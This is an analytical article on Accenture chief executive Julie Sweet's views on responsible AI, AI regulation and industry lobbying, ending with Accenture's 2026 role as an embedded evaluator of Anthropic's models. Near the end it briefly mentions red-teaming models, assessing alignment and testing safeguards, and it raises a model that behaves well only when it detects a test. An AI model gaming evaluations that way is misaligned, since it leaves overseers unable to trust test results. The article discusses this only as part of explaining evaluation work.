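# Julie Sweet on AI regulation and responsibility: her public statements as Accenture's chief executive

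## Julie Sweet, Accenture and what she means by responsible AI

Julie Sweet, a lawyer by training, is the chair and chief executive of Accenture, a consulting and technology services company whose workforce Fortune (2026) put at 786,000. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Sweet has spoken repeatedly about "responsible AI", meaning designing and using AI so that someone knows its risks, reduces and monitors them, and is accountable for them.

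Before Accenture, Sweet was a partner at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore for ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Julie Sweet*. She told Fortune that the move began when a headhunter called her office, when her children were two and three. She joined Accenture in 2010 and spent five years as its general counsel (its most senior lawyer) and chief compliance officer, responsible for making sure the company followed the law and its own rules. She then ran the North American business, Accenture's largest market, before becoming chief executive in September 2019 and also chair in September 2021.

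Accenture works between the companies that make software and the companies that use it. In a statement to the US Senate, Accenture (2023) described itself as the largest independent technology services firm in the world and the top partner of most leading technology and AI companies. A typical client buys a product from one of those partners and then pays Accenture to choose the uses, put the data in order, change the way people work and train them. Some of the work never ends: Accenture closes the books for more than 70 public companies, Sweet said in a talk that Accenture published. In 2023 the company committed $3 billion over three years to its data and AI practice and planned to double that practice's staff from 40,000 to 80,000. In the year to August 2024 it signed more than $3 billion of new generative AI contracts, by the count in Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024). (Generative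 AI produces text, code, images or other content on request.)

Accenture has a commercial reason to want AI to be trustworthy, because clients who distrust AI buy less AI work from it. It can also make money by selling services that make AI more trustworthy.

### How she defines responsible AI

Accenture had a formal definition of responsible AI early in Sweet's time as chief executive. Its 2020 *United Nations Global Compact* report described responsible AI as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention" to empower employees and businesses and to affect customers and society fairly. The stated benefit was that companies could then "engender trust and scale AI". The definition rests partly on intentions, which are hard to check from outside a company or even within it.

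In November 2021 Fortune published a commentary under Sweet's byline, *Accenture's Julie Sweet* (2021). Most of the piece urges chief executives to spread AI through their companies faster. Responsible AI is the last of its four priorities, after strategy, specialist teams and training. She stressed that top executives should be in charge of it ("The C-suite must own this") and asked them to set up principles and processes for fairness, transparency and accountability. She did not say what would count as fair, or how an executive would find out whether the processes worked.

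She gave a practical answer to the second of these at AI Day, an event that the software company Salesforce held in New York on 12 June 2023. (TechTarget's *Salesforce moves forward with secure, private generative AI* confirms the date and the remark.) Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had brought up the lawyer who filed court briefs written with ChatGPT, and asked her about trust. Sweet mentioned that she had led work on responsible AI for the Business Roundtable, a US lobbying association of chief executives, and then offered the audience a test. According to the transcript from Salesforce, a business leader should be able to pick up the phone, call someone in the company and hear the answers to five questions:

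- Where is the company using AI?
- What are the risks?
- How is the company reducing them?
- How is it monitoring them?
- Who is accountable?

She said that anyone who cannot do that does "not yet have responsible AI", and added that Accenture's own programme is "just like every other compliance program". That comparison explains most of what she means by responsible AI. A company that wants to prevent bribery lists the places where it could happen, sets controls, checks them and names a person to answer for them. Sweet had been responsible for such programmes when she was chief compliance officer, and she approaches AI the same way.

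### The test applied to a bank

A hypothetical bank uses one AI system to score applicants for personal loans and another, a chatbot, to answer customers' questions on its website. The chief executive calls and gets these answers.

| Sweet's question | Lending model | Customer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it in use? | All personal loans under $50,000 | The website, and also a supplier's call-centre software that nobody had listed |
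| What are the risks? | Unequal approval rates between groups; scores that go stale when the economy turns | Invented fees and promises; leaks of account details |
| How does the bank reduce them? | Tests before launch; a loan officer reviews borderline refusals | Answers drawn only from approved documents |
| How does it monitor them? | Monthly approval rates for each group | No regular check since launch |
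| Who is accountable? | The head of consumer credit | Unclear: marketing bought it and the IT department runs it |

The bank fails, but in one call its chief executive has learned that it has a chatbot in a place nobody had recorded, with no monitoring and no owner. Asking these questions takes no technical knowledge and no money. In an interview with HFS Research, a firm of industry analysts, Arnab Chakraborty, who later took charge of responsible AI at Accenture, suggested making the first question harder by asking several people which AI the company uses. If five different answers come back, he said, the company does not have its use of AI under control.

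The lending model passes Sweet's test. Suppose, though, that among applicants with the same repayment record it approves 70% from one group and 55% from another, and that the head of consumer credit knows this, reports it monthly and has decided to accept it. The bank can still answer all five questions, but a refused applicant has no one to phone. The test establishes whether a company knows its risks and has put someone in charge of them, but not whether the risks are acceptable or whether the bank should be using a model for this purpose at all.

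A further weakness is that the chief executive hears only what the person on the line believes. In a survey by EY (2025), a rival professional services firm, 18% of chief executives said their organisations had strong controls for fairness and bias in AI, against an average of 33% across top executives. A chief executive who calls may therefore have more doubts than the colleague who answers. A confident answer is weak evidence unless somebody has checked it, as auditors do in other compliance programmes.

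Sweet offered the phone call as only "one very practical piece" of responsible AI. Accenture also publishes a list of principles with more moral content, including that all models should treat all groups equitably and that the company should act to limit harm when it deploys AI. The bank's 15-point gap appears to breach the first. But the principles don't set a threshold either, and a bank could argue at length about what "equitably" requires, so somebody has to decide, whether a board, a regulator or a court.

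### Accenture's own programme

Sweet told the Salesforce audience that the audit committee of Accenture's board oversees its responsible AI programme. An audit committee consists of the directors who supervise a company's accounts and internal controls, so reports to it reach people who do not work for the chief executive. In a press release announcing a new post, Accenture (2024) dates its first commitments on AI to 2017, when it wrote them into its code of business ethics, and the company-wide programme to 2022.

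The programme follows the same order as the phone call. Staff record where Accenture uses AI and for what. A screening step then sorts the uses by risk, with categories that follow the European Union's AI Act, and the higher-risk ones get a detailed assessment and measures to reduce the risk. Accenture tests systems before release and monitors them afterwards. According to its 2024 research report, *From compliance to confidence*, the company screened thousands of uses in a year. The report does not state how many of these uses the company changed or stopped, which would be more useful to an outsider. Training is the other large component. Ethics and compliance courses are compulsory for the 30,000 people who work most directly with AI, and the company said in late 2024 that more than 700,000 employees had learned the basics.

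On 14 May 2024 Accenture appointed Chakraborty as its first chief responsible AI officer. He oversees the internal programme, which Sweet and the general counsel sponsor, and sits on its steering committee with the general counsel, the chief technology officer and the head of data and AI. On paper this answers Sweet's fifth question well, because Accenture has named someone.

The difficulty is that Chakraborty both oversees Accenture's own use of AI and helps sell AI oversight to clients. He told HFS Research that his role belongs to Accenture's data and AI practice, which sells AI work, and that his task was to build it out "as a business focus". The press release had the same double purpose. Its headline was about helping clients scale generative AI, and it announced new advisory services, a paid service that monitors clients' AI, and academies for their boards. The general counsel and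 the audit committee provide some check, but how much depends on whether they ever overrule the practice, which Accenture's published accounts do not cover.

### Trust as a condition for growth

In a later magazine interview, Sweet tied responsibility more closely to business results. She said that trust is the foundation for using AI, and that companies will innovate if they have it but hesitate to go beyond pilot projects if they don't. Her example was a product that Accenture had built for businesses that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a company's behalf. Human employees get a memo and a course when a compliance policy changes, but personnel departments have no equivalent for software, so the product retrains all of a company's agents to follow the new version.

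If the invented bank lowers the maximum fee its staff can waive, a chatbot still using the old limit will keep making promises the bank no longer honours. A tool that updates every agent at once would fix this, but it would spread a bad policy just as quickly. Like the phone call, the product only helps a company carry out its decisions, whether or not they are good.

In the same interview, Sweet claimed that Accenture had a responsible AI programme before anybody knew the words. That is hard to accept, because Accenture dates its company-wide programme to 2022, and the consultancy BCG (2021) had already surveyed more than 1,000 large organisations about the maturity of their responsible AI programmes, using that term.

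There is some support for the larger claim that trust makes AI grow. In the survey behind *Thrive with responsible AI*, which Accenture ran with Amazon's cloud division, 74% of the organisations that flagged AI risks had paused at least one AI project in the past year. The evidence for a financial return is much weaker. Accenture cites an average 18% rise in AI-related revenue for companies with fully developed responsible AI, but that figure is an average of executives' guesses about a stage none of their companies had reached on Accenture's own scoring. Accenture also says that its compliance programme "contributed to" an 800% rise in its generative AI revenue in a single year. It may have, but businesses everywhere began buying generative AI in the same period, and Accenture offers no way to separate the two causes.

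### The seller's diagnosis

An obvious objection is that Accenture sells services to address the problems it describes. Sweet made little effort to hide the connection. At AI Day she went straight from the five questions to how Accenture helps companies set up such programmes, then advised the audience to choose partners "like Salesforce", whose event it was.

A commercial interest does not make a diagnosis wrong, and the objection only slightly weakens the five questions, because a board can put them to its own managers without hiring anyone. It applies more strongly to Accenture's statistics. The company has often presented the same two figures as the gap between what businesses say about responsible AI and what they do. Chakraborty told HFS Research that 96% of top executives had called the risks of generative AI one of their highest priorities, while only 2% had put responsible AI fully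 into operation.

The 96% was originally the share of executives who "support some level of government regulation around AI". Accenture reported it that way in its November 2023 statement to the Senate, and its case study on responsible AI uses the number in the same sense. A footnote in the Senate statement gives the source as Pulse of Change, which Accenture's *Pulse of Change* (2024) describes as a quarterly survey of top executives. Fierce Electronics reported that one wave from 2023, probably the relevant one, covered 2,207 executives in 13 countries. Even executives who want very little regulation could say they support "some level" of it. Saying so is also not a promise to do anything, so a company in the 96% and outside the 2% is not necessarily acting against its stated views.

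The 2% is harder to trace. Accenture credited it to "our research" in the May 2024 press release, and its case study adds that companies "self-identified", so the figure reflects how they described themselves. Neither document names a survey. The most likely source is a survey that Accenture designed with Stanford University and ran from January to March 2024, with answers from senior leaders at 1,000 companies in 19 industries and 22 countries. Accenture scored each company from 0 to 100 on three measures: its organisation (sponsorship, governance, training and so on), the steps it takes against particular risks, and its handling of generative AI. The three scores count equally towards a total, which places the company at one of four stages.

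| Stage | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Has set principles | 8% |
| Has established a programme | 78% |
| Has put responsible AI into practice | 14% |
| "Pioneer": fully operational | 0% |

The 2% figure does not appear here or in the separate measures, where the share of pioneers was 9%, 0.8% and 3%. Its origin remains unclear. Amazon still repeated it in August 2024 when launching a responsible AI platform that the two companies were bringing to market.

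The survey's result also depends heavily on the definition of "fully". A pioneer must, among other things, shape new standards and be known as a leader in the field, which by definition most companies cannot be. Accenture adds that "what is mature today will likely be different in the months to come", so nearly every company will always need help to meet the standard. The same respondents rated themselves much higher on single components; 76%, for example, said they had fully put their governance model into operation. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* puts the share of organisations with comprehensive and forward-looking programmes at under 1%, but the Forum wrote it with Accenture, so it is not an independent check.

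In 2022 Accenture reported that 97% of companies expected regulation to affect them and only 6% felt fully prepared, according to insideBIGDATA's *New Accenture Research on Responsible AI Reveals How Organizations Can Prepare* (2022).

There is still good reason to think that many companies manage AI badly. BCG, which also sells advice, found in 2021 that 55% of its respondents overestimated the maturity of their own programmes, which suggests that companies rate themselves too highly in surveys. The Stanford survey's narrower results are more telling because they closely match Sweet's questions. More than half of the companies had no systematic way to identify AI risks, and 52% of those using generative AI had no measures in place to monitor it. Executives had little reason to invent such admissions. These results suggest that about half of large companies could not answer the questions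 in her phone call, which is a stronger reason to make the call than the 2% figure.

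## How she thinks governments should regulate AI

Sweet gave her fullest account of AI regulation in January 2022, when the Business Roundtable published two documents that its members wrote under her leadership. One sets out ten principles for companies, and the other makes ten recommendations to the US government. The recommendations favour updating existing law and writing rules for particular uses of AI over passing a new law on AI in general. Since then she has spoken often about what governments should learn, teach and build, but much less about what they should require.

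### The Business Roundtable initiative

By February 2021 Sweet sat on the Roundtable's board and chaired its technology committee, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). Alfred Kelly of Visa had taken over the committee by the time the initiative launched on 26 January 2022, but Business Roundtable (2022) credited Sweet with leading the chief executives who developed it.

The Business Roundtable drew up its guidelines quickly, starting discussions only in July 2021, according to Kahn (2022), *CEOs of America’s biggest companies detail how to achieve ‘responsible A.I.’*. Sweet told Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that 61 chief executives from 18 industries had helped directly with the drafting, and that surveys and workshops had gathered views from the Roundtable's more than 230 member companies. She described the result as a consensus. Asked whether any company had objected, she replied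 "Not to my knowledge", according to Meyer and Murray (2022), *Why the Business Roundtable just released new guidelines for ‘responsible’ A.I*. Guidelines that so many large companies can accept are unlikely to include anything that would badly hurt one of them.

She argued for acting then because companies were starting to use AI at scale and could not easily add safeguards later. "You cannot reverse engineer responsible A.I.," she said.

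Two of the ten principles for companies deal with governance. The other eight cover diverse teams, unfair bias, explainable systems, workforce training, monitoring, data, security and company culture. Some of the guidance is concrete, such as always telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Companies should also explain, as far as they can, how a system reaches its results, but the document doesn't prescribe a method.

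The Business Roundtable's recommendations to government are three pages long, and a House subcommittee later placed them in its records. The group wanted officials to fit rules to specific uses "rather than broadly regulating any technology or application outright". The table applies the most important recommendations to the hypothetical bank that uses a model to decide on personal loans.

| Recommendation | What it could mean for the lending model |
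|---|---|
| Write rules for particular uses | The rules cover credit decisions, whatever software the bank uses |
| Start with existing law | The bank's regulator explains how current lending law applies to the model |
| Add narrow new rules only for gaps | If current law has nothing on models that go stale in a recession, the regulator writes a rule on that alone |
| Aim enforcement at bad actors | The regulator goes easier on a bank that can show a serious effort to comply |
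| Align with other countries | American and European regulators agree on what "explainable" means |
| Spend public money on training | The government helps pay for courses for loan officers and hires AI specialists of its own |

The Roundtable also asked for incentives for companies to assess themselves and for "safe harbors", which protect a company from penalties if it follows agreed practices. Its request for more spending on government technology would directly benefit Accenture, which sells that kind of work.

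### The argument for updating existing law

Sweet told Kahn that it was important to "update and embed" AI in existing regulation, because the alternative was ambiguity, complications and higher costs. Her remarks and the Roundtable's text together make an argument in four steps:

1. The risks of AI depend on what people use it for.
2. Regulators in each sector already oversee those uses.
3. A separate law on AI would overlap with their rules and add ambiguity and cost.
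4. Governments should therefore update existing rules, and write new ones only where they find gaps.

The risk of most business software depends on how it is used. The same model can do little damage drafting advertisements and a lot summarising patients' records for a surgeon. But a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Suppose a developer trains a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, then sells access to thousands of companies, including the bank. The banking regulator will check whether the bank's chatbot invents fees, but neither it nor any other customer's regulator has reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. The danger would remain even if the developer had no customers, since somebody could steal the model.

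Some states now regulate such models directly. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires safety assessments, public safety documentation and incident reports for frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, according to the software industry's trade association BSA (2026). New York has passed a similar law. BSA noted that these laws address national security problems such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Sweet's maxim supports this kind of rule, because if nobody can reverse engineer responsible AI, part of the responsibility has to begin with the company that trains the model, well before a bank or hospital buys it. She was speaking ten months before the release of ChatGPT, however, when few companies built their products on general-purpose models.

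The claim that sector regulators already cover uses of AI is strong for lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, and entitles refused applicants to reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The claim is weaker for companion chatbots, which have no sector regulator and fall mainly under general consumer protection law. The Roundtable allowed for new rules in such cases, but did not specify in its recommendations who should look for the gaps or how soon, so harm could continue for years while agencies argue over who is responsible.

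Sweet contrasted her approach with the EU's draft AI Act, which was to apply across industries. She said the Roundtable did not think an overarching law would work well in the United States, which already had many competing federal and state rules for particular industries. The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests, because the Act adopted in 2024 also regulates AI largely by use. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk ones such as credit scoring and hiring, and places few requirements on most others. Unlike sector rules, the Act applies to every sector, so it can cover a use even if no sector regulator has considered AI. The final version also added duties for developers of general-purpose models, regardless of what their customers do with them. These duties address the weapons example better than sector rules can.

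Sweet had a point about overlap, because the Act as adopted applied on top of the EU's existing rules for products such as medical devices, leaving some companies with two sets of requirements to reconcile. But a law that applies across sectors doesn't have to cause confusion, as the Roundtable itself had argued about privacy. In its framework for a national privacy law, which appears in the House record with its AI recommendations, the Roundtable called for one "consistent, uniform framework" across industries and suggested bringing some sector rules into line with it. A single law may suit privacy better than AI, because handling personal data varies less across industries than using AI does. Still, how much confusion a general law causes depends mostly on whether it replaces older rules or adds to them.

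Sweet's conclusion therefore works well for uses that a capable regulator already oversees, but there may be no rule to update for dangers that come from a general-purpose model itself.

### What the critics said

Murray, then Fortune's chief executive, doubted that the initiative would make every company behave responsibly, since the Roundtable "has no enforcement tools". Kahn saw it partly as an attempt to win business-friendly rules while Congress was considering a crackdown on the technology industry. He also noted that it was less prescriptive than some AI ethicists wanted.

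*Navigating The Business Roundtable’s Roadmap For Responsible AI*, by the research firm Forrester, called the roadmap's principle on unfair bias too vague or incomplete to be useful. There are more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness, so a company could choose one that its model already meets. Forrester also wrote that the roadmap overlooked privacy and lacked two essentials, checks on suppliers and thorough testing. The missing supplier checks matter for the invented bank, whose unlisted chatbot was inside a supplier's call-centre software. Forrester sells research on all these subjects and referred readers to it throughout, but the gaps are easy to see without that research.

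The strongest defense of the guidance is that it was practical and early. Kahn acknowledged that it explained how to carry out each of its principles, while many ethics frameworks stop at broad principles. Sweet told him that the group wanted recommendations executives could use, and that different industries would need different methods. Murray thought it was clearly good that chief executives were considering AI's social effects before using it widely, and wished social media companies had done the same a decade earlier.

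That is a fair argument for publishing the principles but a weak one for relying on them. Two years later, more than half of the large companies in a survey Accenture designed with Stanford still had no systematic way to identify AI risks. The survey was international and did not single out Roundtable members, so it does not directly test the initiative, but it suggests that good advice had not spread very far by itself.

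Aiming enforcement at bad actors can also miss the harm done by careless ones. A careless bank can refuse as many creditworthy people as a dishonest one. Good faith is a sensible reason to reduce a fine, but the people the bank turned down still need a remedy.

### A question about the Senate

On 16 January 2024 Sweet was on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos with Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked her where the Senate should focus and where it should not.

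Sweet responded to Al Olama's remark that governments' first reaction to a technology they don't understand is to ban it. According to the transcript from the World Economic Forum, she said that "when the leaders don't understand it, they just try to regulate it". She added that leaders in government and business needed to understand AI in depth and deploy it responsibly. On talent, which she called her "passion", she said governments and companies had to work together on reskilling, or training people for different work. She did not name a rule that the Senate should pass or avoid.

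Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, offered three a few minutes later:

- Regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and leave the technology itself alone.
- Hold the developers of models legally accountable if they misuse data or let others apply their models badly.
- Encourage an open ecosystem and not a closed one, because AI brings an economic advantage.

Krishna's rules were specific enough for a senator to agree or disagree with, although they would need far more detail before anyone could vote on them, and IBM has its own commercial interests in AI. His first rule was close to the leading recommendation in the Roundtable document Sweet had overseen two years before, so she could easily have given the same answer. Her answer covered only the last two of the document's ten recommendations, on education and training.

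Starting with education is reasonable, because legislators who misunderstand a technology can write rules that miss the danger or block something useful. But Rounds had already told the panel that senators had begun with nine closed-door information sessions with experts. Accenture had taken part in this effort. When it appointed Arnab Chakraborty as its responsible AI chief, it said he was a member of the Senate's AI Insight Forum. The senators had been studying AI for months by then, and the question was what they should do next. Sweet's remark also makes regulation sound like a result of ignorance, although she and 60 other chief executives had themselves recommended rules after studying the subject.

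### Sovereign AI and global standards

Sweet spoke again about officials' understanding of AI in a Bloomberg Television interview at Davos on 22 January 2026. She said that regulators and regulated industries needed training led by their own leaders, and that industries could not expand their use of AI if regulators blocked it. The second point is true in one sense, since a bank cannot use a system that its regulator forbids. But she gave no example of a regulator blocking AI for a bad reason, and some blocks are justified. If the invented bank's lending model unfairly turned down applicants from one group, it would be the regulator's job to stop it.

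In the same interview she encouraged governments to plan for data centres as part of a long-term strategy, particularly for "sovereign AI". The term usually means AI that a country can run on computers and data under its own control, so that a foreign company or government cannot cut it off. Bloomberg's *Accenture CEO Says Countries Need Data Centres for Sovereign AI* (2026) quotes her as saying, "We're helping countries do that." She was openly recommending a service that Accenture sells to governments. Her advice may still be good for a country with cheap electricity and sensitive public data. A smaller country might do better to rent capacity or share it with its neighbours, but a consultancy that earns money from building has less reason to recommend those options.

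She came closer to proposing rules on 19 February 2026, in a speech at an AI summit in India. She said the biggest fundamental change needed was for companies and countries to "pound the table for global standards". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Julie Sweet* (2026) and to Outlook Business' *India Doing Great Job of Embedding AI in Education*, she wanted the standards to cover safety and the industries where AI could do the most good. For example, she said that if one country lets drug companies use the latest AI to discover and test drugs and others do not, the companies cannot expand the method, and the most vulnerable people tend to suffer.

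This fits the Roundtable's earlier recommendations on international alignment, but it leaves out who would write the standards, whether they would be binding, and whether a country could set stricter ones. Those details matter because in her example the cautious countries are the problem, and a common standard would make them less cautious. For a dangerous model, the standard might instead have to restrain the most permissive country. Common standards would also help Accenture, which could sell much the same service in many countries.

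This is in some tension with sovereign AI. A country can run its own data centres and still follow international rules, but governments often want control over AI so that they can set their own rules.

### What the Roundtable has asked for since

The Roundtable has continued to lobby on AI, and its requests have grown more specific. In July 2023, it repeated the main recommendations in a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Business Roundtable, 2023). It praised the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework and asked that companies be free to choose their own safeguards in line with it.

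By March 2025 the Business Roundtable had shifted its emphasis to state laws. It counted more than 700 AI bills in 47 states and asked for a federal law with "strong preemption", meaning that it would override state laws on the same subject. The 2022 recommendations had not asked for this. The legal journal Just Security found that federal preemption was a common theme in the 2025 submissions. The Business Roundtable also wanted regulation to address real-world threats, not "conjectural harm".

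In September 2025 the White House science office, OSTP (2025), asked the public which regulations were holding AI back. The Business Roundtable's October reply went further than its previous letter. The Roundtable counted over 1,100 state bills, asked for "broad federal preemption", and cited California's frontier model law as an example of state AI legislation. It repeated that regulation should apply to uses of AI rather than to models. Yet it also asked the government to encourage "targeted transparency and accountability requirements for frontier models", such as published results of safety tests. With this modest exception, the Roundtable conceded that some rules should apply to a model before anyone uses it.

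Two other requests in the letter fit poorly with positions the Roundtable's members had taken before. The 2022 document had urged officials to apply or update existing rules, but the letter asked the Federal Reserve to declare that its guidance on banks' models does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The Roundtable may believe that the guidance suits older statistical models better, but excluding the newer systems would leave a gap unless other rules covered them. The letter also asked the Federal Trade Commission to modify or drop its ruling against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake online reviews. The Roundtable objected that such rulings could make developers liable for other people's fraud. Krishna had told the Davos panel that developers should be legally responsible for letting others apply their models badly, and the Rytr case shows how much companies can disagree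 about the limits of that responsibility.

The White House has since moved towards preempting state AI laws. After Congress left preemption out of a defence bill in early December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order favouring it on 11 December, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House published a framework on 20 March 2026 in which it urged Congress to override "burdensome" state AI laws. The Business Roundtable welcomed the framework in a statement from its president, Kristen Silverberg.

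Sweet does not appear to have commented publicly on preemption or on the federal AI bills of 2026. Her 2022 complaint about a confusing patchwork of overlapping rules makes it plausible that she agrees with the Roundtable, but the lobby has more than 200 chief executives as members, and its letters do not necessarily reflect her opinion. Her 2022 comments on the EU's AI Act also do not show what she thinks of later changes to it, because they concerned a draft without the rules for general-purpose models.

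### Her seats on policy bodies

Sweet is also a trustee of the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings and brings companies and governments together to discuss AI policy through its AI Governance Alliance. Accenture has worked closely with the Forum on responsible AI, and Chakraborty helped to shape the alliance.

In 2026 she joined the AI for Good Global Commission, according to the commission's page *Commissioner — Julie Sweet*. The commission belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, at whose event Sweet had offered her five-question test. Other members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026).

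The commission meets once a year, studies problems and issues calls to action, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*. It cannot make rules. Its three subjects are access to AI, the use of AI against global problems, and how much intervention responsible AI needs and who should intervene. The last is close to the question Sweet did not address in 2024.

Axios doubted that the group could agree on concrete goals while governments remained far apart on regulation, but expected more from its plans to bring AI to people without internet access. The commissioners first met in Geneva in July 2026 and, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. Almost any government or company could support that call without changing what it does.

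## Who answers for the safety of the most advanced models

Sweet's preference for rules on particular uses of AI does not settle who should deal with dangers in the model itself. She came closest to answering in a December 2023 Financial Times interview, which the trade association BIIA reposted. A month earlier, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had removed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him under pressure from staff. Accenture was selling tools based on OpenAI's models through a partnership with Microsoft.

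Sweet said it was "not my responsibility to figure out whether OpenAI has got the right governance". She said Accenture's job with any foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products) was to understand the model and its risks, then help clients profit from it while managing those risks. She also said she was comfortable with how much developers disclosed about how their models worked.

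### The developer's duty and the deployer's

In her answer, Sweet assigns one duty to the developer, which builds the model and governs itself, and another to the deployer, the business or public service that uses the model. Accenture helps with the second. This division is sensible for many failures. If the invented bank lets its chatbot promise refunds that its own policy forbids, the bank is at fault, regardless of how OpenAI's board behaves. Accenture also had no seat on that board and no power to inspect the company, so it could hardly have vouched for OpenAI's governance.

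But a client has good reason to care how its supplier is run. Had OpenAI's staff left with Altman, the bank might have had a chatbot that nobody could maintain. Careful companies ask about a supplier's stability before signing a contract, and Forrester had criticised the Business Roundtable's roadmap for leaving out supplier checks. Without taking sides in the boardroom dispute, Sweet could have advised clients to have a second model ready.

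The division works less well when a model has a flaw that no client could detect. Suppose the model behind the bank's chatbot gives ruinous financial advice about once in a million conversations. The bank tests it with 10,000 conversations before launch, which gives it roughly a 1% chance of seeing the flaw. If 1,000 companies each hold a million conversations a month on the same model, the flaw will appear about 1,000 times a month. Each company will have about one case a month, which it may not notice and, if it does, will probably take for a freak error.

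This bank could answer all five of Sweet's questions and still miss the danger. The developer is much more likely to find it, because it can examine how it trained the model and compare reports from all its customers. Accenture could help a little by comparing incidents across its clients, but an outside consultancy can understand a model only as far as the developer allows. Sweet's argument therefore depends heavily on her comfort with the developers' transparency. If they disclose too little, Accenture cannot do the job she described, and somebody with better access has to check the developer's work.

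### Whether cautious customers make AI safer

In the interview, the newspaper also paraphrased Sweet as arguing that companies' caution should ease fears of AI development outpacing people's ability to control it. In her quoted remarks, she explained that most chief executives still had nobody who could answer even the first three questions of her phone-call test, but the "good news" was that they were not trying to leap over that gap.

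This kind of caution protects people from bad deployments. A bank that delays its chatbot for a year can't mislead customers with it during that year. But caution does much less about the danger in her premise, which concerned the development of AI, because developers can train a more capable model while most of their potential customers are still running pilots. Weak sales might eventually slow training by leaving developers with less money, but investors can fund years of work before sales arrive.

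The caution was also partly involuntary. Sweet said in the same interview that most companies' data was not in good enough order for them to use AI, and that she expected generative AI to be a big part of Accenture's business in three to five years. She offered the poor state of companies' data as reassurance, but Accenture was being paid to fix it. By 1 October 2026 she was telling investors that AI was "now embedded across all of our work" (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*).

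### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In September 2026 Accenture took on part of the job that Sweet had said was not hers, though at a different developer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just proposed slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, staff of an outside organisation who work inside an AI developer to test its models and safeguards. Days later, on 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as the first organisation to provide them.

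Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the main tasks. Accenture's staff will:

- evaluate models and "red-team" them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses;
- assess their alignment, or whether they behave as their developer intends;
- test the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse.

The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, which outside evaluators normally don't have. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and speak directly to Anthropic's staff. This would give them a better chance of finding the one-in-a-million flaw, because they could look for its causes as well as wait for it to appear.

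Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to assess how a developer operates and to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which is close to checking its governance. Sweet's 2023 position does not rule this out, because she was talking about a company that had not asked Accenture to inspect it. She does not appear to have explained publicly how the new work fits with her earlier answer.

Faculty, a British AI firm that Accenture agreed to buy in January 2026, leads the work. The purchase gave Accenture specialists in safety testing, who can judge whether a test would have caught a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The compliance work that Sweet usually describes requires a different skill, which is checking that a model was tested and the form signed. Accenture had employed these specialists for less than a year when Anthropic chose Accenture, so the case for its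 competence rests mostly on Faculty's record.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) combined the two sums in its headline. This total is a forecast of spending on capacity and does not show what Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work. Spread evenly, Accenture's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of its annual revenue if every quarter matched its latest.

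When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report their findings. The lack of reporting standards is particularly important to outsiders. If an evaluator could tell only Anthropic about a serious problem, the warning might still make the model safer, but the public would have no way to know whether Anthropic had acted on it.

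Anthropic wrote that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility". This agrees with Sweet's division of duties, but the arrangement adds a third duty, the evaluator's. If Accenture's staff overlook a dangerous flaw, Anthropic is responsible for the flaw, and someone should also answer for the poor inspection. Investors can sue a negligent financial auditor, and regulators can bar it from practice. No comparable system exists yet for embedded evaluators, which leaves Sweet's question about who is accountable partly unanswered.

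### What Accenture earns from Claude

Long before it became an evaluator, Accenture had a commercial relationship with Anthropic. Accenture (2024) announced in March of that year that it was working with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division to help organisations build generative AI applications. Amodei called their joint efforts "the swiftest path" for businesses wanting to deploy such systems responsibly.

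The relationship grew considerably in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The agreement also gave tens of thousands of Accenture developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. Accenture confirmed the deal would last three years but declined to comment on its financial terms.

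Accenture is therefore both a customer of Anthropic and a seller of work based on its models. By September 2026 it was the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, The Next Web, 2026). On its sales page for this work, Accenture offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and full-scale deployment "with less risk". It also promotes Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty's evaluators found that a new Claude model was dangerous, their finding would undermine their employer's sales pitch.

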